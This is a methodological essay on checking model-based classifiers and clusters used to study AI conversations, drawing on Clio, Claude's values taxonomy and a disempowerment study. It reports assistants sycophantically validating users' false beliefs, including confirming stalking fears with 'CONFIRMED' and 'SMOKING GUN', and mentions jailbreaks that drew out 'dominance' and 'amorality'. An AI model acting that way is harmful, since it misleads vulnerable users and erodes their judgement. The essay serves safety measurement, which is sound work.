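The taxonomy has five kinds of value because Huang and colleagues asked for five, not because the data determined that number. The finding that practical and epistemic values make up more than half of all mentions also depends on how the model sorted a few common values. "Helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of conversations, and conversations have 4.0 values on average, so it accounts for about 5.9% of all mentions. If it is in the practical category, moving it to the social one would reduce the practical and epistemic share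 from 53.6% to about 47.7%, and social values would overtake epistemic ones.

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may not be typical. The values matched the reviewers' judgement in 79 of the 80 cases (98.8%). But the reviewers saw the model's list and its reasoning, and judged whether the list covered what they would have thought of themselves. People tend to accept a plausible list more readily than they would produce the same one unaided. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between the reviewers, and describe this as a limitation.

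The reviewers also found cases with no clear answer. If a user asks Claude to write a prayer, the model may list "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. Even if measured accuracy is high, such a label may describe the text the user requested rather than Claude itself.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, that the method may have simplified some values to fit a category or put them in the wrong one. It adds that Claude, which did the sorting, may have been inclined to find behaviour close to its own principles. Huang and colleagues observe that many of the values fit the aims of Claude's training (to be helpful, honest and harmless) and take this as a sign that the system generally behaves as intended. This evidence is weaker because a model trained towards those aims also named the values. Huang and colleagues reply that the same training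 may help Claude to recognise the principles behind a response.

The lower levels of the taxonomy have been useful regardless of how the top is divided. The rare values included "dominance" and "amorality", which Anthropic had tried to train Claude not to express. The company thinks these most likely came from jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. The researchers passed possible cases to its safety teams, and did not need to know whether "dominance" was a social or a personal value to do so.

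Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) organised the same 3,307 values differently. Researchers grouped them by hand into 339 broader values, and Claude marked each of these as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and arrived at four scales: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

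None of these scales corresponds to one of the five earlier categories. For example, accuracy and efficiency both lie towards the rigour end of one scale, but the earlier descriptions associate precision with epistemic values and efficiency with practical ones. Both arrangements can be useful, because the earlier taxonomy groups values with similar meanings, while the scales group values that appear in the same conversations. The scales match how users and Anthropic's staff describe particular models, which gives them some outside support. However, together they capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values and, like the earlier taxonomy, they are one of many possible ways to arrange those values.

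Researchers elsewhere have adapted the taxonomy. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study of models debating who is at fault in a dispute, started from the second tier because it had a manageable number of values. The researchers narrowed the list to values relevant to judging fault and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to apply it. They also stressed that the taxonomy reflects conversations with one family of models acting as an assistant.

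## Combining the clusters with categories reasoned from first principles

The taxonomy of Claude's values contains only values that a model found in real conversations. Safety researchers also need to look for harms that are rare or haven't happened yet, so they have to decide beforehand what would count as one. The researcher in the tenant example might reason that an assistant does harm when it withdraws sound advice even though the user has offered no new fact or argument. This first-principles category covers an assistant that drops a warning about a fatal drug interaction, even if the sample contains no such conversation. A classifier built on the definition can return a count of zero, which clustering can't do because every cluster has members.

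Clusters show forms of a behaviour that the researcher didn't think of. A researcher who defines "giving in" from first principles will probably picture users who insist or lose their temper, but the clusters may show that many users just mention a friend.

A ready-made list of categories can fail in both directions. Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab*, describe collecting more than 3,000 personal goals from 1,759 people in Colombia. Psychologists already had a well-known taxonomy of goals, but it had no category for education, which came up again and again. It did have one for hedonism that focused heavily on sexual pleasure, a goal that no participant reported. For this project, the unused category was useless. In safety research, an unused category can be a result, provided that the harm would have been visible if it had occurred.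 (People may not tell a researcher about their sexual goals.)

### Theory first, data first, or alternating

Starting from theory works well when researchers already understand a harm, when a behaviour is too rare to form a cluster, or when they want to compare their results with earlier ones. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) took its category definitions and classifier prompts from earlier large-scale research on ChatGPT and applied them to Australian conversations in WildChat, which makes the results easier to compare. However, the researchers did not manually check these classifiers themselves, reasoning that the earlier work had already validated them. WildChat's users are unusual, so even a small check would have been worthwhile.

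Carmona-Díaz and colleagues say that starting from the data makes sense when the theory is too abstract or disputed, the relevant dimensions are poorly understood, or several sets of categories would suit the study's purpose. They had a GPT model read the goals and write a taxonomy, and told it not to rely on existing ones. It may have relied on them anyway, since it had probably read them in training. They also point out that countless taxonomies fit the same dataset, so the prompt has to explain what the research is for. In their prompt, they explained that the study was about income and progress towards goals, and asked for categories based on areas of life. The model could have sorted the same goals by difficulty or by who would benefit, so the researchers had made an important choice about how to divide the goals before the model read any data.

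Alternating between clusters and categories reasoned from first principles suits most safety questions, because researchers usually know roughly what harm they fear but not what it looks like in a conversation. They draft a definition of the harm, look at some data, revise the definition and look again. This makes it hard to tell which parts of the final categories came from reasoning and which came from the data. Researchers also can't use the data that shaped the definition as an independent test of it.

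### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is the largest study described here to combine a reasoned definition with clustering. It first defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

The researchers illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, against their own values. Or it might draft them a public comment that misstates their view. Each can happen without the other two, which is a good reason to have three categories.

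A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their own health. That creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never misuses it. The three forms are:

- reality distortion potential, where a conversation could give the user false beliefs
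- value judgement distortion potential, where the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant
- action distortion potential, where the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner

Sharma and colleagues also defined four amplifying factors, which may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowerment themselves. These are treating the assistant as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis. They chose factors that stood out in early looks at real conversations and that a single transcript can show. A factor that builds up over weeks, such as losing touch with friends, would be harder to include.

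The main text presents the three forms as following from the definition, but the appendix describes a process that combined theory and data. The researchers first had a model summarise matters of power and empowerment in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then clustered the summaries and used the clusters, along with first-principles reasoning, to develop both the forms and the factors.

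Each form and factor has four levels of severity, from none to severe. For value judgements, for example, "mild" means that the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion, and "severe" means that the user systematically leaves moral judgement to it. To settle the boundaries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up examples and asked a researcher to rate them until the model considered the boundary clear. The main analysis then had four steps:

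1. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. It removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233, or about 7%.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations on every form and factor. On a small test set, its ratings were usually within one level of a person's.
3. The same model summarised what it had seen of the relevant behaviour in each conversation, separately for each form or factor and each level of severity.
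4. K-means grouped the summaries, and a model described each cluster, using illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two forms were rarer. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. The subject made a large difference. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. (Small classifier errors can greatly distort rates this low.)

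Separate classifiers checked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They detected actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, but no actual distortion of value judgements. The test for value judgements was stricter, however. For reality distortion, the user only had to state a false belief that the assistant had created or strengthened. For value judgements, the user had to adopt a value from the assistant, regret it later, and blame the assistant, all in the same conversation. Few people would do that even if the harm were common, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the zero as evidence that it doesn't happen.

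The clusters add detail to the rates. In one cluster, users described being stalked or watched, and the assistant treated ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users' stories became more elaborate as the conversations went on. In another, the assistant wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them. Users sent these with little or no change and came back for the next one. Developers can use a rate such as 0.076% to estimate how often a problem will occur, and the clusters can help them decide what to change, such as how the assistant responds when someone asks whether a glitch proves they are being watched.

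### When the clusters show that a category is wrong

The classifier for authority was meant to find users who placed the assistant above themselves, for example by asking its permission to sleep. The 539 conversations it flagged as moderate or severe also included users who made the assistant call them "Master" and behave like a servant. This was the second most common of five kinds of relationship, after treating the assistant as an expert or mentor. Sharma and colleagues call it a classifier error. The classifier evidently detected the language of hierarchy regardless of whether the user or the assistant was dominant.

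The clusters revealed this because they described what the flagged conversations contained. The rates alone wouldn't have revealed it, since a wrongly flagged conversation adds to the count just as a correct one does. The clusters also led the researchers to suggest that commanding a servile assistant might disempower people in a way the factor's original definition didn't cover, by inflating their sense of their own authority.

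The mistake may affect more cases than they say. They illustrate users calling the assistant "Master" with a cluster description that mentions 15 to 20 cases with comments like "Problem solved, my master" in code or in the assistant's replies. If the assistant wrote those words, it was presumably addressing the user, so these cases belong with the reversed ones.

Researchers can also use clusters to test whether a definition is too broad. In one cluster of about 50 instances under action distortion, people had the assistant write entire news articles, mostly on military and political topics, and asked for text that would evade AI detectors. These instances meet the definition because the articles involve political judgements and the users contributed little beyond instructions. But a person who mass-produces articles for social media may be doing exactly what they want. The researchers could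 keep the cluster as an unexpected form of disempowerment, or narrow the definition to exclude it. They can't settle this by clustering, because the choice depends on why delegation is harmful.

### Giving every member of a cluster the same trait

Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know how common particular behaviours were within each form. For reality distortion, 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential produced 132 cluster descriptions, averaging 55 conversations each. Claude Opus 4.5 coded the descriptions, noting, for example, whether each mentioned invented facts. The researchers then used the size of each cluster to estimate the share of conversations with each behaviour. If the description of a cluster of 80 conversations mentioned invented facts, they counted all 80 as containing them.

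A cluster description usually covers what most members share, so this procedure tends to exaggerate common traits and lose uncommon ones. The table illustrates this with invented figures and assumes that all clusters are the same size.

| Trait | Conversations that have it | Descriptions that mention it | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant validates the user's belief | 80% | All | 100% |
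| The user's story becomes more elaborate | 55% | 9 in 10 | 90% |
| The assistant invents facts | 15% | 1 in 20 | 5% |

The real results show a similar pattern. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism of reality distortion, and outright fabrication was rare. That order may well be right, but the procedure probably makes the gap look wider than it is. A cluster's description may also mention something that only some members do. One of the study's descriptions of attachment notes that about half of the users called their own behaviour a problem. If a model coded that trait as present for the whole cluster, its estimated share would roughly double.

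The published charts show a 95% confidence interval for each share, which accounts for sampling error. For a share of 60%, the interval extends about one percentage point either way if the calculation treats the 7,200 conversations as separate observations. But the model read only 132 descriptions, and 132 observations would give an interval of about eight points either way. Neither interval accounts for inaccurate descriptions, cluster members that lack the described trait, mistakes by the coding model, or the different clusters another run would produce.

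Authority had only eight clusters, each containing an average of one eighth of the 539 conversations. Coding a single cluster differently could therefore change a share by about 12 points, but an interval based on 539 separate conversations would extend at most about four points either way.

The researchers warn that their cluster descriptions were not always faithful to the conversations, and that the study offers a broad picture rather than precise estimates. A better design would have used the descriptions only to suggest traits, then had a model look for each trait in every conversation. Checking all 7,200 conversations would have been a small job compared with rating the 110,233 that Claude Opus 4.5 had already rated.

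### Categories that start from a small sample

Neumann and colleagues scored every item separately in their study of system prompts. Once they had seven topics, they used a model to check each of the 1,309 prompts for each topic, first as a whole and then in pieces about a sentence long. Technical instructions about tools and the operating environment appeared in more than 40% of prompts for general-purpose systems, but in far fewer of those written for a single purpose. Unlike the shares in the disempowerment study, this comparison doesn't depend on everything in a cluster being alike.

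The hand coding of 41 prompts that seeded LLooM had produced 51 codes in seven themes. Comparing those themes with the seven final topics gives a rough idea of how much difference the larger dataset made. "AI identity and capability" became two topics, "behavioural control" disappeared as a separate topic, and the other five remained under somewhat different names.

Because of the seeding, this much continuity proves little. The seeds may also have been unrepresentative, because most of the 41 prompts were official prompts from AI companies, while 1,107 of the full 1,309 were for single-purpose chatbots such as a German teacher for beginners. Neumann and colleagues therefore ran concept induction on the single-purpose prompts and found that every resulting theme fitted into their original seven. This only weakly supports those seven, because a theme as broad as "behavioural control" could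 include almost any instruction.

The seeds were also summaries of what the 41 prompts contained, not first-principles categories, so they could hardly direct the search towards anything those prompts lacked. A safety researcher might add a seed based on reasoning about harm, such as "instructions to hide a conflict of interest from the user", and see whether the tool finds any.

Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, criticise categories that a model derives from a single set of conversation logs. They call such categories brittle, because categories that fit their source well may not suit another platform. Researchers then have to rebuild them each time, which makes results from different systems hard to compare. The criticism applies to most cluster-based taxonomies, including that of Claude's values. It applies less to the disempowerment study, because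 the study's definition doesn't mention Claude and its researchers published their prompts for use on other assistants.

Shelby and colleagues built their taxonomy by alternating between data and theory, asking throughout what the user is requesting of the AI system. They hand-coded 899 conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, another public collection. Then they searched earlier research for kinds of request that were rare in their data and added, for example, requests for help remembering something on the tip of the user's tongue. The taxonomy has 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes.

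They had decided beforehand to stop once more data yielded no new strategies or modes and the taxonomy met five standards, such as being concise and easy to extend. To test the taxonomy, the first author applied it to 294 new conversations. All 1,247 user messages fitted, and no new strategy or mode appeared.

The test was easier to pass than it sounds because the new conversations came from the same two collections, one person did the labelling, and the taxonomy includes a place for messages that nobody can interpret. A sample of 294 is also too small to detect rare behaviour reliably. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a new kind of request, there would be a 75% chance of seeing none. Missing rare requests matters less for a general vocabulary of what users ask for than it would for a list of harms, where the rare kinds may be the serious ones. The literature search helps with rare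 requests that somebody has already studied, but researchers still have to work out what else to look for.

### Findings that were already in the definition

Choosing a theme in advance can make a study circular, because the clusters then seem to confirm that the theme matters. In the disempowerment study, the screening, the ratings and the summaries all concerned disempowerment, so the clusters were bound to be about it.

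Statements about what the flagged conversations have in common can be circular, because some of those features were conditions for being flagged. The overall rates don't have this problem, because they could have been zero. The table compares four of the findings with the classifiers' instructions.

| Finding about the flagged conversations | Was it in the instructions? |
|---|---|
| Validating the user's beliefs is the main way that assistants distort reality | Yes, the mild and moderate levels both describe sycophancy |
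| Users rarely question a false belief or push back | Yes, pushing back counts towards a lower rating |
| Assistants use emphatic words in capitals, such as "CONFIRMED" | No |
| Users make the assistant call them "Master" | No, the instructions describe the reverse |

The first two findings add little to the assumptions about assistants and users already in the instructions. The last two are discoveries, because nobody had told the classifier to look for them.

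A comparison between two forms can be circular in a less obvious way. Sharma and colleagues report that reality distortion usually escalates during a conversation, while value judgement distortion usually stays at the same level. But the model's instructions for reality distortion were to consider the cumulative effect, and to treat increasingly confident claims that the user gradually accepts as a sign of distortion. The instructions for value judgements contained nothing similar. The difference may be real, since a conspiracy theory can be developed further than an opinion about a partner, but it may also come partly from the instructions.

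A cluster description can also be circular if its wording comes from the classifier's instructions. The instructions for authority gave "you know better than me" and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as examples, and the description of a severe cluster quotes users as saying "you know better than me" and "I submit". Readers who can't open the conversations can't tell whether users often write this, whether the classifier favoured conversations that resembled its examples, or whether a model writing illustrative quotes copied the phrases from its prompt, if its prompt included them.

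The equivalent mistake with the tenant's conversation would be to flag only conversations in which the user offered no new evidence, cluster them, and conclude that users who change an assistant's mind rarely offer evidence.

### Safeguards

Running a neutral facet, such as "What did the user and the assistant each do, in order?", alongside the themed one shows how much the theme has shaped the summaries. If themed summaries describe an assistant that endorsed a persecution story, but neutral summaries of the same conversations describe one that listened and suggested seeing a doctor, the theme has probably distorted the themed summaries. A neutral run on a random sample is less useful for rare harms, because larger clusters could easily absorb them.

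The researcher can instead have the model answer the neutral question about both flagged conversations and unflagged ones on the same subjects, without telling it which are which. Suppose users push back in 10% of the flagged conversations about relationships and 12% of the unflagged ones. Then a lack of pushback is normal in conversations about relationships and is no particular sign of disempowerment. A large gap would be harder to interpret, because the classifier selected conversations partly for a lack of pushback. For a feature that was not in the classifier's instructions, such as the emphatic capitals, a large gap would be good evidence of a link to disempowerment.

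A fixed list of categories also needs a category for whatever doesn't fit. Carmona-Díaz and colleagues told their model to put meaningless answers under "Not applicable". A safety study needs a second option, "other", for conversations that make sense but fit none of the definitions, because new kinds of harm would end up there. For example, if the researcher sorts users' objections into "new fact", "new argument" and "repetition", the tenant's friend doesn't fit any of them well. A large or growing "other" group is a reason to cluster its contents and revise the list.

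Looking for counterexamples means searching for harmless conversations that meet the definition and harmful ones that don't. For example, an assistant that correctly guides someone through responding to an overdose could receive a bad rating for action distortion. Under the instructions, step-by-step directions in an emergency count as distortion if the assistant repeatedly directs the user's choices, yet Sharma and colleagues argue elsewhere that immediate safety should come before empowerment in a crisis.

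The screener may have removed some of the second kind. It excluded users with malicious aims because the researchers didn't think an assistant should empower them. But if an assistant convinces someone that a neighbour is stalking them, that person might then ask for help hurting the neighbour. The screener could have discarded that conversation as malicious, although it would show one of the worst outcomes of reality distortion. Reading a sample of the conversations excluded for malice, where privacy rules allow, would show whether this happens.

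Finally, researchers should fix their definitions before they draw the sample for their final results. The disempowerment study did this reasonably well for its main rates, since the early clusters came from conversations that users had rated, and the rates came from a separate random sample of ordinary use. Its trend analysis, which found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, is weaker in this respect because it used rated conversations, the same kind of data that had helped shape the categories. If the early examples came mostly from recent months, the classifiers might recognise recent forms of the problem better than older ones, which could account for part of the rise.

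Researchers who have settled on a definition can still address faults that appear later. When a cluster reveals a mistake such as the reversed authority, they can report the original rate along with the mistake, correct the classifier, and measure again on conversations that weren't used to make the correction.

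## Testing whether the summaries and clusters are accurate

To find out how often the model is wrong, researchers have to compare its answers with those of people who have read the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues did this separately for each stage of Clio. Half of their material came from randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, and half from conversations that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

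### Clio's accuracy at each stage

Reviewers first read 200 conversations and judged whether each summary "accurately reflects the exchange". They then checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, and 1,094 assignments of clusters to broader categories.

| What reviewers judged | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | 93% | 98% |
| Is the cluster's name accurate? | 99% | 96% |
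| Is the broader category's name accurate? | 95% | 99% |

The combined figure for summaries is 96%, but it gives flagged conversations half the weight, which is far more than their share of ordinary traffic. For a random sample like the one containing the tenant's conversation, 93% is the better estimate. Because that figure comes from only 100 conversations, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. That would mean between 3,000 and 14,000 inaccurate summaries in every 100,000.

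The result also depends on how closely the reviewers looked. Ramnath and colleagues' annotators also counted small errors and found far more faults, though they were checking a different model's summaries. A reviewer answering one broad question could easily accept a summary that puts two events in the wrong order.

On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The mistakes were often subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. But the reviewers looked only at what each cluster contained, so they could not notice conversations that belonged in it but had been placed elsewhere. For example, a cluster of 400 conversations about case studies could pass this check even if another 600 were scattered across other clusters.

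Claude and people also rated how harmful each of the 200 conversations was on Clio's scale from 1 to 5. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores only to compare conversations. It can't show whether the scores themselves are right, because a model that gave 2, 3 and 4 wherever people gave 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly. The correlation might also be lower in ordinary traffic, because half of this sample was flagged conversations, which are fairly easy to tell from harmless ones such as a chat about recipes.

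A check by METR has a similar limitation. To estimate how much time a coding assistant saves, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without it. According to Anthropic (2026), such estimates correlated with the recorded completion times from an earlier study of developers. Recorded times are a firmer standard than a reviewer's opinion, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were doubled.

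Checking each stage separately can miss errors that carry over from one stage to the next. Suppose the tenant's summary wrongly says the assistant approved of her plan from the start. A reviewer who compares that summary with a cluster named "Assistant supports the user's financial decisions" would call the assignment correct.

### Conversations with known topics

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole system on conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning and investment. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing divided each category into narrower subjects, such as how the S&P 500 compares with other indexes. Claude wrote several opening messages for each subject, varying the length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 conversations. A second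 set of 19,488 covered 18 concerning topics, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures.

Clio summarised the conversations and formed the base clusters without access to the categories. Tamkin and colleagues then supplied the correct list of top categories, and Clio assigned each cluster to one of them. It placed 94% of the ordinary conversations and 84% of the concerning ones under the category Claude had written them for. Random guessing would have placed 5% of the ordinary conversations correctly.

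The 94% figure is good evidence that the summaries preserved the topic and that the base clusters seldom mixed very different topics. It is much weaker evidence that Clio can discover categories, because Clio was given them in this test. Tamkin and colleagues also ran the system without supplying the categories, but they judged those results by eye. Most were sensible, but Clio divided the conversations about books mainly between a category for literature and one for "complex global issues in politics, culture, and society". Such a result would be hard to score because a discussion of a political novel could reasonably go in either.

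The categories were also large, averaging nearly 1,000 conversations each, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would find a kind of misuse that appears in only ten conversations.

The conversations were probably easier to sort than real ones. Claude wrote each one to fit a narrow subject, whereas real users drift between subjects, paste in half a document or never explain what they want. Claude then summarised its own text, and its usual phrases for a subject may have made the summaries more alike. The same doubt applies to the results by language. Across 15 languages, accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, but model-written Georgian is unlikely to contain much dialect or slang.

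Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness explains part of the lower score on concerning topics. Claude may have been vague both when summarising these conversations and when writing them, and vague writing would make the test data worse. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. These problems make it hard to tell how well Clio sorts real conversations about harm.

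Both the reviews and the synthetic test concerned topics, so Anthropic warns against citing their results for facets about behaviour or emotion. Almost all readers of the tenant's conversation would agree it was about rent, but they might well disagree about whether the assistant gave in. A facet about behaviour therefore needs its own test, and percentage agreement can be a poor way to score it.

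### Cohen's kappa and rare behaviour

Suppose two people read 100 conversations and decide whether the assistant gave in.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 2 | 4 |
| First coder says no | 4 | 90 |

The coders agree on 92 conversations, but most of these are ordinary conversations in which nobody would see a problem. Each coder said yes to six conversations, and only two conversations got a yes from both.

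Cohen's kappa allows for this by estimating how often the coders would agree by chance, given how often each says yes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both coders would say yes in 0.06 × 0.06 of cases and no in 0.94 × 0.94, for a total chance agreement of 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A classifier that labelled every case "no" would agree with the first coder 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the second coder, but its kappa would be 0.

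Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one answer is very common. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, two annotators judged nearly every item correct, and on some tasks kappa was exactly 0 because one of them marked every item correct. The study therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two coders in the table, AC1 would be 0.91.

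The same 100 judgements therefore give 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the statistic. The higher number fairly describes how well the coders agree on conversations in general, but a safety researcher mostly wants to know whether they would pick out the same harmful ones. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), for example, three models labelled treatment advice. They agreed nearly all the time on one label because each almost always answered "false", but the low kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers deserved the label. Publishing the four counts in the table lets readers calculate whichever statistic they need.

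### Anthropic's study of emotional conversations

The *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes how Anthropic validated behavioural labels. The study used Claude to find conversations in which people sought things like counselling or companionship, and to record whether the assistant pushed back. Three raters practised on 11 conversations and resolved their disagreements. They then independently labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by sending feedback.

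Claude agreed with the raters 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was a request to create content, 89.8% on pushback and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. The 84.3% is perhaps the most impressive, because there were seven options and a conversation could fit several. The pushback figure is hard to judge without knowing how often Claude pushed back. If it had done so in 10 of the 100 conversations, a program that always answered "no" would have reached 90%. The appendix doesn't report kappa or how often the raters agreed with one another on the final 100.

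The study also tracked users' emotions by having Claude rate the sentiment of their first three and last three messages. The researchers found that conversations tended to end slightly more positively than they began. Anthropic tested Claude's sentiment ratings on public datasets of labelled text. Claude correctly classified 92.4% of film reviews, which were labelled either positive or negative, but only 67.6% of tweets, which could also be neutral.

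Most of the disagreements arose because the collections defined sentiment as what people thought of a subject, while Anthropic's prompt told Claude to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. The prompt gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. Someone who moved from distress to calm about dying would therefore count as having improved. A classifier could follow this definition perfectly and still mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether users were safer at the end of a conversation.

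The researchers also checked whether the study's categories had missed anything. Claude judged which of 116,015 conversations were emotionally significant, and 86% of the significant ones also fell into at least one of the six emotional categories. The rest often concerned medical information, dreams or poetry, which the researchers had meant to exclude. But Claude also assigned the categories, so this check would not reveal a kind of emotional conversation that Claude doesn't recognise.

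### Severity ratings in the disempowerment study

The main text of *Who's in Charge?* reports that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a person's. This figure is based on 50 English conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. One person rated each conversation on seven scales, one for each of the three forms of disempowerment and four amplifying factors, giving 350 ratings. The researchers included extra conversations that an early classifier had labelled severe, because a random sample might have contained none.

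Of the 350 ratings, 260 (74%) matched the person's exactly, 77 were one level off, and 13 were further off. That puts 96% within one level, but ratings this close are common by chance on a four-level scale. Two raters who chose levels at random, using each equally often, would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time, since 10 of the 16 possible pairs are equal or adjacent. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts reasoning from court decisions, reports an extreme case. For one quality, all pairs of ratings were within one point and 78.6% matched exactly, yet kappa was −0.11, meaning agreement was slightly worse than chance.

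Errors of one level also matter, because several of the study's main findings are counts of conversations rated moderate or severe, and a mild conversation misrated as moderate adds to the count. The published figures don't show how many of the 77 one-level errors were between mild and moderate.

The test is also too small to show whether the classifier raises false alarms, because fifty conversations can't reveal an error rate of 1%. About 1,140 conversations in the main sample received a severe rating for reality distortion. If the model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read, nearly all of the severe ratings would be false alarms.

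Sharma and colleagues tested the screener on 5,000 conversations. It removed 11.7% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe for at least one form of disempowerment. This test compared the screener with another model's ratings rather than a person's. The test conversations came from users who had given feedback, and the screener removed 78% of them, compared with 93% of the main sample. It may therefore have removed a different share of the relevant conversations in the main sample.

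The classifiers for harm that had actually happened received the least testing. The researchers revised the prompts until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of real examples. They argue that false alarms must be rare, because an imprecise classifier would have produced many when they searched a larger set for those examples. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many real cases the classifiers missed.

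### Testing on the cases that shaped the prompt

A prompt, like a definition, needs to be tested on conversations that were not used to write it. Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations for each facet and found that Claude agreed with them 56% of the time. They used the disagreements to revise the prompts until agreement on the same conversations reached 100%. The revisions were probably worthwhile, but the 100% shows only that the prompts work on those conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 75%.

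They also ran the facets on 10,000 other WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. They measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The facet on how users treat the assistant's output scored 0.80. A low score can expose a facet that gives nearly every conversation the same label, but a high score doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because a model that assigned them at random would score 1.

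*Disclosed Human-Capital Disruption and Firm-Specific Risk* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about their workforce, handles the same problem more carefully. Its author labelled 50 excerpts and used them to write the criteria. The final classifier agreed with 76% of those labels. The author describes this figure as a measure of how faithfully the classifier follows the criteria, not of how well it would do on new text.

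### A validation plan

To test a classifier for "the assistant withdraws a claim after an objection that contains no new fact or argument", the researcher in the tenant example should first set aside conversations that were not used to write the definition or the prompt. If the researcher can't access the company's logs, these conversations must come from a public collection or from users who agreed to share them, and the results may be less reliable for other users' conversations.

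At least two people should then label the same conversations. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four annotators labelled 12,980 records, but only one person saw each record, so even that large effort could not show how often people agree. Without that figure, a classifier's kappa of 0.5 is hard to interpret. It might mean that the classifier is poor, or that the question has no clear answer. (Even people who agree can all be wrong.)

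The labellers need to know the subject, and for some harms they should include people whom the harm affects. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how models treat disability, four annotators rated how harmful prompts were. They ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order, but each gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own disability. They agreed much less on whether a model's response was harmful, with an average kappa of 0.31, and their agreement was close to chance for responses that expressed pity. A panel without disabled people might have agreed more but missed harms that these annotators noticed.

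Labellers should read everything that the classifier read, without seeing its answer. When *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) checked a classifier of model outputs, one item was impossible to label correctly because the labelling sheet cut off the text before the relevant passage. Reviewing only the 13 cases in which the person and the classifier disagreed led to 10 changes, all in the classifier's favour, and raised kappa from 0.71 to 0.94. A review of disagreements alone can only raise agreement, so it should also include some of the cases in which both agreed.

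The number of cases to check depends on how precise the estimate must be. If the classifier is right in 90% of checked cases, its true accuracy probably lies between 79% and 96% with 50 cases, and between 87% and 93% with 400. For rare behaviour, the number of positive cases matters more than the total. If the classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 600 would contain about six flagged ones. The researcher should sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately, then scale each result up to the size of its group. The figures below are invented.

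| | All conversations | Checked | Assistant really gave in | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 750 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 400 | 4 | 990 |

The classifier was right about 546 of the 600 conversations, or 91%. Its precision is a respectable 75%, but its estimated recall is only 43%, because the four missed cases represent about 990 in the full sample. With so few missed cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 23% to 66%. Checking more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged would narrow the range, since most of the missed cases are probably among them.

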